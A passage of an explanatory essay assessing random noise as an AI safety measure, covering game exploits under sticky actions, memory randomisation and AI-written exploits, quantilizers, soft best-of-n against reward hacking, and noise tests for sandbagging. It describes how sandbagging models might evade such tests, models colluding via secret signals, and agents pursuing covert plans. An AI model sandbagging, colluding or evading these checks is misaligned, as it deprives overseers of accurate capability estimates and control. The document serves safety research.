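A later version shows even more clearly that scores before and after retraining don't isolate the effect of noise. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) searched and retrained on eleven games. In seven of them, the retrained networks scored higher under noise than the searches had without it. In Montezuma's Revenge, the average rose from 24,758 to 43,791. Scores fell by 43% in Gravitar, 26% in Venture and 3% in Solaris, and stayed the same in Freeway.

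The authors attribute the gains to retraining being better than searching at finding small improvements, and to each network being able to learn from the best of ten paths. An agent that practises under noise can therefore gain more from the practice than it loses to the noise. The same would presumably be true of an exploit if someone rewarded the agent for it.

Retraining does not always work. In the 2019 experiments, it succeeded in 40% of attempts when the network learned from one path and in all five attempts when it learned from ten. In another game, Pitfall, Ecoffet and colleagues could not retrain a network on the full-length paths but succeeded with paths cut to half the length. They suspect that the network confused rooms that look alike, so the failure may have had little to do with noise.

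They also describe a case in which retraining would be impossible. A robot has to cross a busy road, and there is a bridge some distance away. In a simulator where the traffic never varies, a search will find a lucky path between the cars and keep it, because it is shorter than the route over the bridge. If the traffic then becomes random, no amount of practice makes the direct crossing safe. A program that had to deal with random traffic from the start would be more likely to learn to use the bridge.

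Some precise plans, such as going through a narrow gap, can depend on skill, because a player that sees its position can correct for small errors. Crossing the road at random depends on luck, because the dangers appear too late to avoid. Noise is a lasting obstacle only to plans that depend on luck, and only if the agent has no safer route, such as the bridge or the earlier road with spare tyres.

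### Exploits under sticky actions

Programs have found at least two shortcuts in Montezuma's Revenge while sticky actions were on.

One came from a version of Go-Explore, in the 2021 paper, that trains a network to play its way back to each place instead of restoring saved games. The network played with sticky actions throughout, and in early trials Ecoffet and colleagues found that removing them made the task much easier. The game has no penalty for losing a life, and the network learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or to return quickly to the entrance of a room.

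Because of the habit, the network often reached the treasure room on its last life, and a bug in the emulated game prevents a player on the last life from moving to the next level. Ecoffet and colleagues solved the problem by ending each game at the first death.

Noise did not prevent this shortcut because dying takes no precision. Many different moves near a hazard will do it, and a late button press may even help. The paper describes the habit but does not measure how common it was at different levels of noise, so we cannot estimate selectivity from this case. It is still a counterexample to the assumption that unintended routes need more exact steps than intended ones, since getting past the same hazard alive would usually have taken better timing.

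The other shortcut involves a previously undocumented bug. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, searched Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions at the usual 25%. Their program runs 128 copies of the game at once. When the character in one copy dies, the program replaces that copy with a duplicate of a more promising one. It ranks copies first by score and then by how unfamiliar the screen looks.

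The bug is in a room with a rope and a rolling skull. If the character is carrying a key, jumps left from the rope and hits the platform where the skull rolls, the game takes the key and awards points. A new key appears in the first room after a while, so the program could fetch it and repeat this indefinitely. The search would then stay on the same level and stop discovering anything new.

The program found the bug despite sticky actions, but it saved its position every 5 to 15 decisions and could return to a saved position after a failure, which a deployed agent usually could not do. For example, the recording with 20 switches has a 0.3% chance of running on time from start to finish, so a player who had to start over after every late switch would need more than 300 attempts on average. A player who could save after each successful switch would need about 27 tries at single switches.

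The discovery therefore shows that a program can find a bug despite noise if it can retry without penalty, but it does not show how often a player could use the bug in an uninterrupted game. Mhammedi and Cohan used a detector to block the bug during the search. Whenever points arrived, the detector checked for that room on the screen and for a burst of movement near the rope just beforehand. If it found both, the program treated that copy of the game as dead.

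Their retrained networks give some evidence about uninterrupted play under noise. Instead of collecting keys from distant rooms, some of the best networks learned to move back and forth between the first room and its neighbour until the key reappeared, which sometimes let them finish a level sooner. Mhammedi and Cohan consider this a feature of the game, because some levels require using that key several times. Whether or not it counts as an exploit, waiting for the key needs little precision, and it still helped with 25% of actions sticking.

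The networks averaged 196,312 points with sticky actions, about four and a half times the 2021 networks' 43,791 at the same noise setting. Noise that limits one generation of programs may limit the next much less, so an operator would have to keep reviewing the setting.

The researchers also did not rely on noise to keep the old treasure-room bug out of their results. They discarded any evaluation game with 30 or more consecutive rewards of exactly 1,000 points, the pattern that the bug produces. This was a precaution, not evidence that any network used the bug under noise. But the filter, the change to the rules about dying and the detector for the new bug all required someone to know what the unwanted behaviour looked like. Random disturbance is meant to work without that knowledge, but in these experiments it was not enough by itself.

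### Robots in simulators

Robotics researchers had used noise against a similar exploit long before. It is cheaper to develop a robot's controller in a simulator than on the robot, but a simulator never matches the world exactly. A controller can score well by relying on a detail that exists only in the simulator, and then fail on the real robot.

Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and the Reality Gap*, tested whether random noise in the simulator would help. They used artificial evolution, which repeatedly copies and varies the best candidates, to design neural networks for a small two-wheeled robot called the Khepera. The networks learned in simulation to avoid obstacles or to move towards a light, and then controlled the real robot. The simulations used different amounts of noise:

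- With no noise, behaviour in the simulator was a poorer guide to behaviour on the robot.
- With about as much noise as the real robot had, the two matched very well.
- With twice that much, the match became worse again.

The first two results are what one would expect if noise removes plans that need unrealistic precision. The third shows that too much noise in a simulator can replace one kind of exploit with another, because evolution can find controllers that depend on the noise. For example, a controller that relies on a random jolt to get out of a corner gets stuck on a steadier robot.

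Here too the noise acted while the controllers were developing, so the experiment concerns how noise affects learning, not how it affects a finished plan. A language-model agent could conceivably show a similar effect. If many of its commands disappeared during training, it might learn to send each one twice, and would then make duplicate payments whenever the noise was lower.

An experiment in the 2021 Go-Explore paper shows that randomness can damage useful precision. A simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and put it on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. For comparison, Ecoffet and colleagues trained the arm with a standard learning method that explores by varying its actions at random, with extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations.

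The researchers examined 20 of these runs. In every run, the arm touched the object with one side of its gripper and, at least once, gripped it with both. But in 18 of them, it gripped the object with both sides at most a tenth as often as it touched it with one, although the two-sided grip earned more reward. Ecoffet and colleagues conclude that the random variation probably kept the arm from repeating a grip it had already found. The arm never put the object on the shelf in any of the comparison runs.

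Go-Explore returned to saved positions without random actions, and its searches found a way to do the task for every shelf. Retraining then produced a reliable network in 198 of 200 runs. In the comparison runs, the randomness affected the arm while it was still learning to grip, so it might reduce a fully trained arm's performance much less. Still, those runs failed at a legitimate task because it needed several exact movements in a row, and harmful plans are supposed to fail for the same reason under the safety proposal.

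## Randomness built to be selective: memory addresses and choice among good options

The random variation that kept the robot arm from learning to grip affected all its movements. Designers can also choose in advance which behaviour the randomness will affect. Operating systems load a program at a random position in memory and tell the program where everything is, so only an attacker has to guess. A theoretical design called the quantilizer picks at random, but only among options that already score well. Because the designers chose where to apply the randomness, it does little harm to useful behaviour in either case, whether or not harmful plans are more fragile than useful ones.

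### Shuffled memory

Everything a running program uses has a numbered position in the computer's memory, called an address. Many attacks exploit a programming mistake to misuse something at a particular address, so the attacker has to know that address. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) makes this harder. When a program starts, the operating system puts its main parts at random addresses and tells the program what they are. The program works as before, but an outside attacker has to guess them.

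If the system draws b random bits, there are 2^b equally likely memory positions, so an attacker's single guess is right with probability 1/2^b. With 16 bits, that is 1 in 65,536. Ordinary programs succeed as often as they would without the randomization, so it is almost perfectly selective against a single guess.

Action noise could not match those odds without also stopping useful work. Cutting the earlier 50-step covert plan's chance of success to 1 in 65,536 would require disturbing about 40% of commands. At that rate, with three extra steps per repair, the 200-step useful task would never finish.

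An attacker who can keep guessing has much better odds. In *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) tested a web server on a 32-bit computer, after adding a flaw modelled on a real one. The server recovered from each wrong guess and kept the same memory layout, so every failure ruled out one position. With 16 random bits, finding the right position takes about 32,768 guesses on average, and in their tests it took 216 seconds.

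Drawing a new layout after every failure stops the attacker from ruling positions out, but this only doubles the average number of guesses, to 65,536. One more random bit would have the same effect. Adding several bits is far more effective because each one doubles the work again. At the speed of the 2004 test, guessing 28 bits would take about ten days and 40 bits about 115 years. Shacham and colleagues therefore suggested moving to 64-bit computers, which have room for more random bits. They also noted that randomised programs are harder for developers to debug and support.

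The strength of address randomization depends on how many random bits an attack must guess, which may be fewer than the system shuffles. Traditional attacks on this system had to guess 25 or 40 bits, depending on whether they could guess the parts separately. The researchers found a variant that needed only 16. Likewise, how much protection action noise gives depends on the least demanding harmful plan the agent can find.

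An operator can notice that somebody is guessing, but Shacham and colleagues point out that taking the server offline denies service to its users, while leaving it running lets the guessing continue. An operator who shut down an AI agent after every suspicious failure would have the same problem, because the agent's work on expense claims would stop too.

### AI-written exploits in 2026

An attacker can also get past the shuffle without guessing if a second flaw in the same software reveals an address. If the system has moved a whole region of memory as one block, the attacker can work out the rest of the region from that single address. Several studies from the first half of 2026 show how often AI agents get past the shuffle.

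In *Where Do LLM Agents Fail in Binary Exploitation?*, Fujiwara, Nishizaka and Sugiyama (2026) gave two agents 28 challenges from recent hacking competitions. Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6, found the flaw in 27 challenges, worked out the randomised addresses in 15 and solved 11. Codex CLI, running on GPT-5.3, found the flaw in 26, worked out the addresses in 18 and solved 16. Most of the agents' failures therefore came before or at the step of working out the addresses.

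The gap narrowed when the researchers doubled the time limit from one hour to two: the agents solved 16 and 23 challenges. For eight of the hardest, the researchers also gave each agent the records of its own failed attempts, and the success rate per attempt rose from 2% to 26%. Part of the protection therefore came from the agents running out of time or repeating their mistakes. These challenges are smaller than real software, where finding the flaw may be the harder part.

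*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 898 flaws from real software, since repaired. Each agent received an input that triggered a flaw and had two hours to turn it into a working break-in. The researchers ran the tasks with the standard defences off, then switched the defences on and repeated only the tasks that the agent had solved. The table gives the number of successes with the defences off and on.

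| Model | Ordinary programs | Browser engine | Operating-system kernel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |
| Four other models combined | 30 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 38 → 0 |

The defences stopped the weaker models completely, but Mythos Preview kept 29% of its successes. How much of the loss came from address randomisation is unknown, because the researchers switched it on together with other protections. The comparison also exaggerates the loss somewhat, because an agent that solved a task by luck the first time might have failed the second time even with the defences off.

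*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a second benchmark, ExploitBench, whose graders rerun the more advanced exploits under several random memory layouts, so an exploit that relies on one remembered address fails. Mythos Preview gained full control of the browser engine for 21 of the 41 flaws. For one flaw, it wrote an exploit that worked almost every time, although the publicly known ones had worked only some of the time. Like the Atari players retrained under noise, the model could produce behaviour that tolerated the randomness.

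Anthropic researchers still consider randomising memory addresses worthwhile. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) distinguish defences that make an attack tedious from those that impose a "hard barrier". They expect the tedious kind to weaken, because a model can work through many tedious steps quickly. They count randomised kernel addresses among the hard barriers.

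The same post describes nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos Preview combined two to four flaws in the Linux kernel, sometimes using one to learn the kernel's memory layout. However, in several thousand scans the model never turned a remotely reachable Linux flaw into a working exploit, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to the kernel's layered defences. It did build a remote exploit against FreeBSD, an operating system that does not randomise its kernel's position. Other defences also did not apply there, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of randomisation. Randomised addresses seem to be a hard barrier only until the attacker has a second flaw that reveals them, and models are getting better at finding such flaws.

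### Which randomness is predictable enough

In an online discussion of AI safety, one commenter drew a narrow lesson from defences like this. If a system does something nobody thought it could do, then somebody's beliefs about it are wrong, and their beliefs about its security may be wrong too. For this reason, the developers of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, treat every crash as a security problem. The commenter concluded that AI safety should rest on behaviour that people understand, and that randomness is acceptable in a few cases where designers know the range of outcomes and can quantify it, such as memory positions and secret keys, but not in the code itself.

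Another participant replied that this attitude to crashes comes from the programming language C, in which one corrupted value can eventually give an attacker control of a whole program. In most other languages, a crash rarely points to a security problem. Someone else disagreed, saying that unexpected behaviour in a safety-critical system is a serious risk in any language.

Action noise does not meet the commenter's standard as it stands. Moving a program in memory doesn't change how it behaves, but a random command changes what an agent does, and nobody can list all the consequences beforehand. Harmless disturbances, such as reading a file twice, would come closer to the standard but would do little to disrupt a covert plan.

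The program that adds the noise can record which commands it altered. This partly addresses the worry about unexpected behaviour, because an operator can still treat strange behaviour as a warning sign if it began before any disturbance.

### Hiding information from an agent

An operator could imitate address randomisation more directly by hiding something that a harmful plan needs. The earlier three-step cheat began by finding the file with a test's expected answers. If the operator gave that file a long random name and prevented the agent from listing the folder, the agent would have to guess the name. The honest solution never uses the file, so hiding it would not affect that solution. Shacham and colleagues cite an older system that used random memory addresses as access keys in a similar way. Its designers found 64-bit addresses large enough, provided that each wrong guess delayed the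 guesser.

This method requires someone to know what the harmful plan will need, whereas the main attraction of action noise is that nobody has to know this. It also works only if useful and harmful plans need different things. An agent that needs git to record its honest changes to some code can also use git to keep a forbidden edit out of the history. ASLR can give the memory layout to the program and withhold it from the attacker because they are separate parties. An AI agent with a covert plan is a single party, so it can use anything the operator tells it for its honest work to carry out the covert plan too.

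### Quantilizers

The quantilizer puts the randomness into the choice of a plan. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in a paper for a 2016 workshop as a less extreme way of choosing than always picking the plan with the best expected result. MIRI's announcement of the paper, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system whose only task is to make money on the stock market. Its task gives it no reason to avoid causing a crash, so if it always picks the plan with the highest expected profit, it will do so even when that plan would crash the market.

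A quantilizer needs a score for each option, a base distribution γ and a fraction q. In the stock-market example, γ might describe the plans that careful human traders come up with, so that γ(a) is the probability that such a trader would choose plan a. The quantilizer then works as follows:

1. It ranks the plans by score.
2. Starting from the top, it keeps plans until the ones it has kept make up a fraction q of the base probability.
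3. It draws one of these at random, in proportion to γ.

Each plan in the top fraction therefore has probability Q(a) = γ(a)/q, and every other plan has probability zero. If one plan straddles the cut-off, only part of its base probability counts. In every case

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the harm that plan a would do, where c(a) is never negative. The expected harm from the quantilizer is

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q) c(a) = (1/q) Σ γ(a) c(a).

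The last sum is the expected harm from the base distribution, so a quantilizer does at most 1/q times as much harm on average as the traders it draws on. People can rely on this limit without knowing c, whereas the Atari researchers had to describe each bug before they could block it. No other method that keeps the probability of every plan within the cap of γ(a)/q can earn a higher expected score, because the quantilizer gives the highest-scoring plans as much probability as the cap allows before it moves to lower-scoring ones.

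Suppose one in a million of the traders' plans would crash the market, and scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100.

| Fraction q | Average score | Highest possible chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (copy the traders) | 50 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10% | 95 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 99.5 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 99.995 | 1 in 100 |

The chance of a crash reaches these limits only if all the dangerous plans are in the top fraction. Going from 100% to 10% nearly doubles the average score, while going from 10% to 1% adds 4.5 points for another tenfold increase in the possible harm. The tradeoff looks this good because many plans in the example score nearly as well as the best one. If one plan scored far higher than the others, picking at random from the top 1% would usually miss it.

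The protection comes from how rare the dangerous plan is in the base distribution, whether or not the plan needs exact steps. A crude three-step cheat that almost no trusted person would consider is as unlikely to come up as an equally rare elaborate one.

### One choice or many

This limit applies to a single draw. Suppose an agent instead quantilizes each command in a plan of T steps, comparing it with what a trusted person would do at that point. Each command then has at most 1/q times its base probability. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so it can be up to

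(1/q)^T

times as high as under the base distribution, and the limit on expected harm grows by the same factor.

Such growth can happen. A harmful plan might have 20 steps, each of which looks ordinary and is what a trusted person would do half the time. That person would complete the whole plan by chance about once in a million attempts (1 in 2^20). If the agent's score ranks the plan's next step highest at every point, a quantilizer with q = 50% takes each of those steps and always completes the plan.

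Here, a longer plan gives the agent more opportunities to depart slightly from trusted behaviour, and the departures multiply. Action noise has the opposite effect, because it makes a plan less likely to succeed as it gets longer. To keep the overall factor at 100 over 200 steps, q would have to be about 97.7% at every step. The agent could then exclude only the worst 2.3% of its choices each time, which leaves it little room to improve on the person it imitates.

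Quantilizing once, over complete plans, brings the factor back to 1/q. These plans can still respond to events, because an option can be a rule such as "if the claim is rejected, look up the expense policy". But somebody would then need a base distribution over complete rules for behaviour and a way to predict how each would turn out. Prediction is necessary because an agent cannot send a hundred payments and keep the best, the way a chatbot can write a hundred answers and discard 99 of them.

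### Where a safe base distribution comes from

Human behaviour is the obvious candidate for the base distribution, but people sometimes do harm, and the quantilizer can make that harm up to 1/q times as common. For example, a trader might write an automated trading program that pursues profit without limit. Few traders would do this, but the plan could score well enough to be in the top fraction, from which the quantilizer picks.

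A defender of quantilizers can reply that the operator knows how rare such behaviour has to be and can choose q accordingly. If people do something disastrous once in a million attempts and the operator will accept one disaster in 10,000, then q can be 1%. But so low a rate is hard to measure. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, an operator would need to observe about three million attempts without a disaster. Nobody has records on that scale for most kinds of serious harm, although the numbers are manageable for minor harm such as a misfiled expense claim.

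In practice, the operator would probably train a language model to imitate people, then sample from it. The quantilizer's limit on harm would then depend on how much harm the model does, so if the model produces a dangerous plan ten times as often as people do, the limit is ten times as high. Testing the model directly would deal with ordinary errors of this kind, but only if it behaves the same way in tests as in use.

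A plan that is safe when a person carries it out can also be dangerous when a machine does. A trader placing orders by hand may do little damage with a plan that would move the whole market if software carried it out in milliseconds. The operator could limit the system to human speed and spending, so that the base distribution describes people in the same position, but this would lose some of the advantage of using a machine.

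Another criticism is that quantilizers are too weak to be worth building. One critic argued that a perfect optimiser whose strategy has to fit into log2(1/q) bits does as well as a quantilizer, up to a constant. For q = 1% that is fewer than seven bits, roughly enough to pick the best of a hundred suggestions. The critic considered the idea a failure because researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs and found it unsatisfactory.

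However, Taylor's title describes the method as one for "limited optimization", and the method's weakness limits the harm. Whether that weakness matters depends on the job. The best of a hundred competent ways to file an expense claim is good enough, but a hundred attempts by competent mathematicians may not include a proof of a hard theorem.

Finally, a computer cannot score every possible plan, but it can draw a manageable number from the base distribution and choose among those. This is already a common way to improve language models' answers.

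### Soft best-of-n sampling

In best-of-n sampling, a developer has a language model write n answers to the same question, scores each with a second model, and returns the answer with the highest score. The score is an imperfect proxy for quality, and as n grows, the winner is more likely to be an answer the scorer has overrated. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the item's value.

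They study a softer rule that chooses at random but favours high scores. If the answers are X_1 to X_n and r(X_i) is the proxy score of answer i, the rule returns answer i with probability

e^(λ r(X_i)) / (e^(λ r(X_1)) + … + e^(λ r(X_n))).

The number λ sets how strongly the choice favors answers with higher scores. At λ = 0 every answer is equally likely, and as λ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. For three answers with scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, setting λ to 2 gives them probabilities of about 61%, 27% and 12%. With λ at 10, the first answer is chosen about 98% of the time. The value of λ affects only the choice among finished answers, while the sampling temperature affects each word as the model writes it.

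A limit like the quantilizer's applies here as well. The returned answer must be one of the n that the model wrote, and the chance that a particular answer is among them is at most n times its base probability. Expected harm is therefore at most n times that of the base distribution, however strict the choice. A softer choice lowers the limit. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the most that one answer can gain is a weight of e^λ against a weight of at least 1 for each of the others, so the factor becomes

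n e^λ / (e^λ + n − 1).

For 50 answers, this is 1 at λ = 0 and about 6.6 at λ = 2, and it approaches 50 as λ grows.

Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under suitable assumptions, the average true quality of the answers chosen by ordinary best-of-n has at most one turning point as n grows. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, fall and then rise, or rise and then fall, which they call reward hacking. With the softer rule, increasing λ raises the average true quality as long as the proxy and true scores are positively correlated among the answers the rule selects. If there is a peak, the best λ is where that correlation reaches zero.

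An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that proxy scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1. The true score equals the proxy score, except that the top 5% of answers are cheats with a true score of 0. With a very large number of answers to choose from, the softer rule gives these averages:

| λ | Average true score | Share of chosen answers that are cheats |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.08 | 92% |
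| 20 | 0.33 | 63% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 39% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 22% |
| 2 | 0.55 | 11% |
| 0 | 0.45 | 5% |

Relaxing a very strict choice raises the true score at first, because it removes more cheats than good answers. Below about λ = 5 the true score falls again, because the rule passes over too many good answers. Even at the best setting, 22% of the chosen answers are cheats, more than four times their share in the base distribution. That setting is best only because cheats in this example are worthless rather than harmful. If each cheat had a true score of −10, any preference for high proxy scores would lower the average true score, and the best setting would be λ = 0.

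The first of the paper's two experiments resembles this example. Khalaf and colleagues had a small language model, Pythia-1.4B, write 60,000 answers to a single prompt. They made the proxy agree with the true score for most answers but reversed the relationship at the top. Under strict best-of-n, the true score rose and then fell as n grew. When the reversal affected only the top 5% of answers, the softer rule with a well-chosen λ gave a true score about 10% higher than strict best-of-n once n reached about 50.

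In the second experiment, they let the errors arise from training instead of planting them. They treated a larger scoring model as the truth and trained much smaller proxy models to imitate its preferences, in some runs after corrupting 25% of the training labels. Each proxy then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Where reward hacking appeared, a suitable λ reached the peak of the true score and avoided the later decline. Where the proxy disagreed with the truth throughout, the best choice was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy.

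These results are about the quality of single answers from small models, and the second experiment used another model's opinion as the "truth". Randomness helped because the overrated answers were concentrated at the very top of the ranking, with good substitutes just below. This differs from the reason behind the safety proposal, since the overrated answers did not need exact steps and no disturbance broke them.

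Khalaf and colleagues' method for tuning λ also needs a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. A developer might get the true scores from a slower, more reliable judge. To score a covert plan correctly, that judge would have to recognise the deception. If it could do so reliably, the operator could use it to reject the plan outright, though a judge too expensive to run on every answer could still be used to set λ once.

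Who writes the candidate answers matters even more. If the suspected agent writes them all and 30% contain a covert plan, a completely random choice will contain one 30% of the time, and favouring high scores may raise that figure. A more trusted model could write the candidates, but it would have to be capable enough to do the work.

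## Noise as a test for deliberate underperformance

An operator who wants a trusted model to write the candidates has to know how capable that model is. Capability is usually measured with tests, but a sandbagging model deliberately scores below its ability. Since 2024, researchers have tried to expose such models with random noise. They hope that noise will disrupt the pretence before it disrupts the ability, just as the safety proposal assumes that noise will disrupt a covert plan before it disrupts useful work.

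### A chess player that holds back

In a 2024 online discussion of sandbagging, one commenter suggested disturbing a model's moves in a game. For example, a chess model with a true Elo rating of 3000, above any human, might play as if it were rated 1500, like an ordinary club player. The tester occasionally replaces one of its moves with a random one. When the model starts losing, it plays better to compensate, and its rating still ends up at about 1500. A model whose true rating is 1500 can't compensate this way, so its rating falls as soon as the noise starts.

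Let H(ε) be the honest player's rating when noise replaces a share ε of its moves, and S(ε) the stronger model's rating at full effort under the same noise. The honest player's rating follows H(ε), while the impostor's follows

min(1500, S(ε)).

As noise increases, the impostor's rating stays flat until even full effort can't maintain it, and then it falls too. A tester who knows how much noise brings honest players of each strength down to 1500 can also estimate the impostor's true strength from the noise level at which its rating starts to fall.

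That stretch may be short. A random move that gives away the queen does more damage to a player who never makes such mistakes than to a club player, who loses pieces anyway. The same noise therefore probably lowers the stronger model's rating more, and the tester would have to use light noise and many games.

The impostor could escape the test by letting its rating fall exactly as much as an honest player's would. The commenter thought this would be difficult. A model may well detect that it is in a strange test, but it would also need information about which models the tester will compare it with and how badly they do under the same noise.

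Another participant pointed out an easier way for a model to evade the test. A strong chess model imitating a 1500-rated player will notice that something is wrong if its queen is gone on the eighth move. It can then keep choosing the move a 1500 player would choose in each position. Its rating will fall by the right amount without any calculation, because it is making the same mistakes as before in worse positions. Noise too slight for the model to notice would avoid this problem, but it would probably be too slight to reveal anything.

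The reply is correct about a model that imitates a weaker player move by move. Such a model responds to each position as the weaker player would, so random moves cannot be used to distinguish it from that player unless the imitation fails in the unusual positions they create. The chess test can detect only a model that plays to reach a chosen result.

*Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately models can underperform on purpose by telling them to answer multiple-choice questions at a set fraction of their ability. Claude Opus 5 normally got 97% right. It still got 98% when told to perform at 80% or 60% of its normal level, but got 22% when told to perform at 40% and about 1% at 20%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score dropped just as suddenly. A model might control its performance more accurately in a chess game, because it can see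 from the board how it is doing, which is harder to tell from a series of separate questions.

Imitating a weaker model seems to be the easier way to underperform convincingly. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, described below, the sandbagging models that were hardest to detect had learned to copy a real one. The chess test would probably miss sandbagging models like these.

It also needs a task in which the model can make up for a slip. On a test with four options per question, replacing a share ε of the answers with random ones changes an accuracy of a to

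(1 − ε)a + ε/4,

whether the model is honest or holding back. The impostor can't do better on the later questions to compensate unless it knows that the tester has altered earlier answers. A long game or an agent's task gives it that chance.

This makes the chess test a poor model for the safety proposal, even though both use action noise. The test works only if the agent notices slips and compensates for them. An agent that can do this while hiding its chess strength could presumably also do it while carrying out a covert plan, which would defeat the safety measure.

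### Adding noise to the weights

The better-studied method changes the model itself. Tice and colleagues presented it in a 2024 workshop paper, *Sandbag Detection Through Model Impairment*, and in a longer version published in 2025, *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*. The tester proceeds as follows:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on a benchmark.
2. Add a random number to each of the model's weights, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
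3. Measure the accuracy again, then repeat with larger values of σ and new random draws.

Noise should rarely improve an honest model's score by much, because the model is already performing as well as it can. In a model that is sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose, noise will sometimes disrupt whatever causes the underperformance while leaving enough of the model's ability intact for its score to rise. The method assumes that sandbagging requires mechanisms beyond those needed to simply answer.

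The workshop paper tests models of several sizes on three sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU covers academic and professional subjects, AI2's questions cover science, and WMDP covers knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. Some models were told to do badly, while others learned to do so through fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. Noise could raise the scores of both kinds considerably.

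The later version adds a setting in which Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion weights, underperformed without any instruction to do so. Noise restored its full performance.

Noise was less effective on models that had learned to underperform. Researchers often study such behavior with password-locked models, which do badly unless the prompt contains a secret password. Supplying the password shows what the model can really do. Noise recovered only some of the hidden ability, and the method's developers described it as a warning sign, not a way to measure a model's full ability.

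Noise can raise a sandbagging model's score even if it destroys the model's ability. Claude Opus 5 scored about 1% in Gan and colleagues' experiment, far below the 25% expected from random guessing, so it must have recognised many of the correct answers and avoided them. If noise reduced such a model to guessing, its score would rise to about 25%. That increase would expose the sandbagging, but only a score well above 25% would show that the model's ability had survived.

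Some sandbagging models choose answers by position instead of avoiding the right ones. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes a test that shuffles the answer options without altering the model. Small models told to underperform tended to favour one position in the list, whichever answer was there. A model that always picks the third option scores about 25% on shuffled four-option questions, so its score would not improve if noise made it guess at random.

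### What the noise breaks

An independent repetition of the experiment shows more clearly how noise affects a sandbagging model. *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities* tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, on 350 school-level maths problems that require a written answer. It compared a normal prompt with one telling the model to be much less capable than usual, using five noise levels and ten random draws of noise.

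Some random draws of noise raised the sandbagging model's accuracy, but others didn't. Sometimes the same draw made the model worse when applied in a small amount and better in a larger amount. A tester who tries only a few draws could easily miss the effect.

The model underperformed mostly by skipping its reasoning and guessing a number. Its accuracy under noise depended strongly on how often it skipped its reasoning, so the noise seems to have helped mainly by making the model reason again. Skipping reasoning is much simpler than carrying out a long chain of deceptive steps, so the experiment shows that noise can stop a model from following an instruction to do badly, but not that noise breaks elaborate deception.

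Sandbagging can also need very little precision. In one of the problems, a monster eats a ship's passengers once every hundred years, and the sandbagging model calculated as if the monster came every year. A correct answer needs every step to be right, so one such mistake is enough to spoil it. On a long problem, noise may therefore damage the ability that the tester wants to reveal more than it damages the sandbagging, much as it hurt the honest solution more than the three-step cheat in the earlier calculation.

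In 2025, another researcher got results that fit this explanation by adding noise to a model's activations, the temporary values it computes while processing a text, instead of its weights. The researcher told Qwen2.5-7B to answer sums like a toddler who can't count. Noise clearly improved the model's accuracy when it had to answer at once, but only moderately when it could reason first, partly because reasoning already tended to override the instruction.

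The same researcher then tested a password-locked model on 32 harder maths problems that needed several steps of written reasoning. Noise did not improve the model's performance at a sampling temperature of zero, where it always chose its most likely next word. At a higher temperature, even the best of 100 random draws helped only a little. Training the model on the best answers it had given under noise did not unlock it.

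### Drawing out secrets

Noise might also reveal influences on a model's answer that its explanation leaves out. In the 2025 experiments, Qwen saw a series of questions in which a square marked each correct answer. When the square marked a wrong answer on a new question, Qwen chose that answer but usually didn't mention the square in its explanation. Noise made it mention the square more often. It never mentioned a square when the examples had none, so the noise was not making it invent the explanation.

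The researcher argued that occasional honesty could be useful even if noise also produced a lot of nonsense. Suppose two copies of a model have agreed on a secret signal that tells the second copy to overlook the first's misbehaviour. Checking a suspected signal is much easier than guessing it, because an auditor can add it to a harmful message and see whether the second copy lets the message through. If noise makes the model reveal the signal once in 10,000 attempts, the auditor can find it by testing all the answers.

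Auditors can also draw out secrets without noise. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a secret without admitting it. One gave hints about a secret word, one followed instructions written in a code, and one gave advice suited to the user's gender while denying that it knew the gender. A second language model, the auditor, then tried to guess each secret. The most effective methods involved writing the start of a reply, such as "My secret is:", and letting the model complete it. Inspecting the model's activations consistently helped the auditor too, but less.

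### Auditing with noise

The UK AI Security Institute and its partners ran the most demanding test of noise as a detector, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A red team prepared five models: two that sandbagged and three honest ones with distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives. A blue team had to find the sandbagging models without knowing how the red team had trained them.

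The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase, and two after it was allowed to train the models. Flipping a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average. The blue team did not use noise during the game, so its defeat is not evidence for or against that method. Taylor and colleagues tried noise afterwards, when they knew which models were sandbagging.

They measured the improvement ratio

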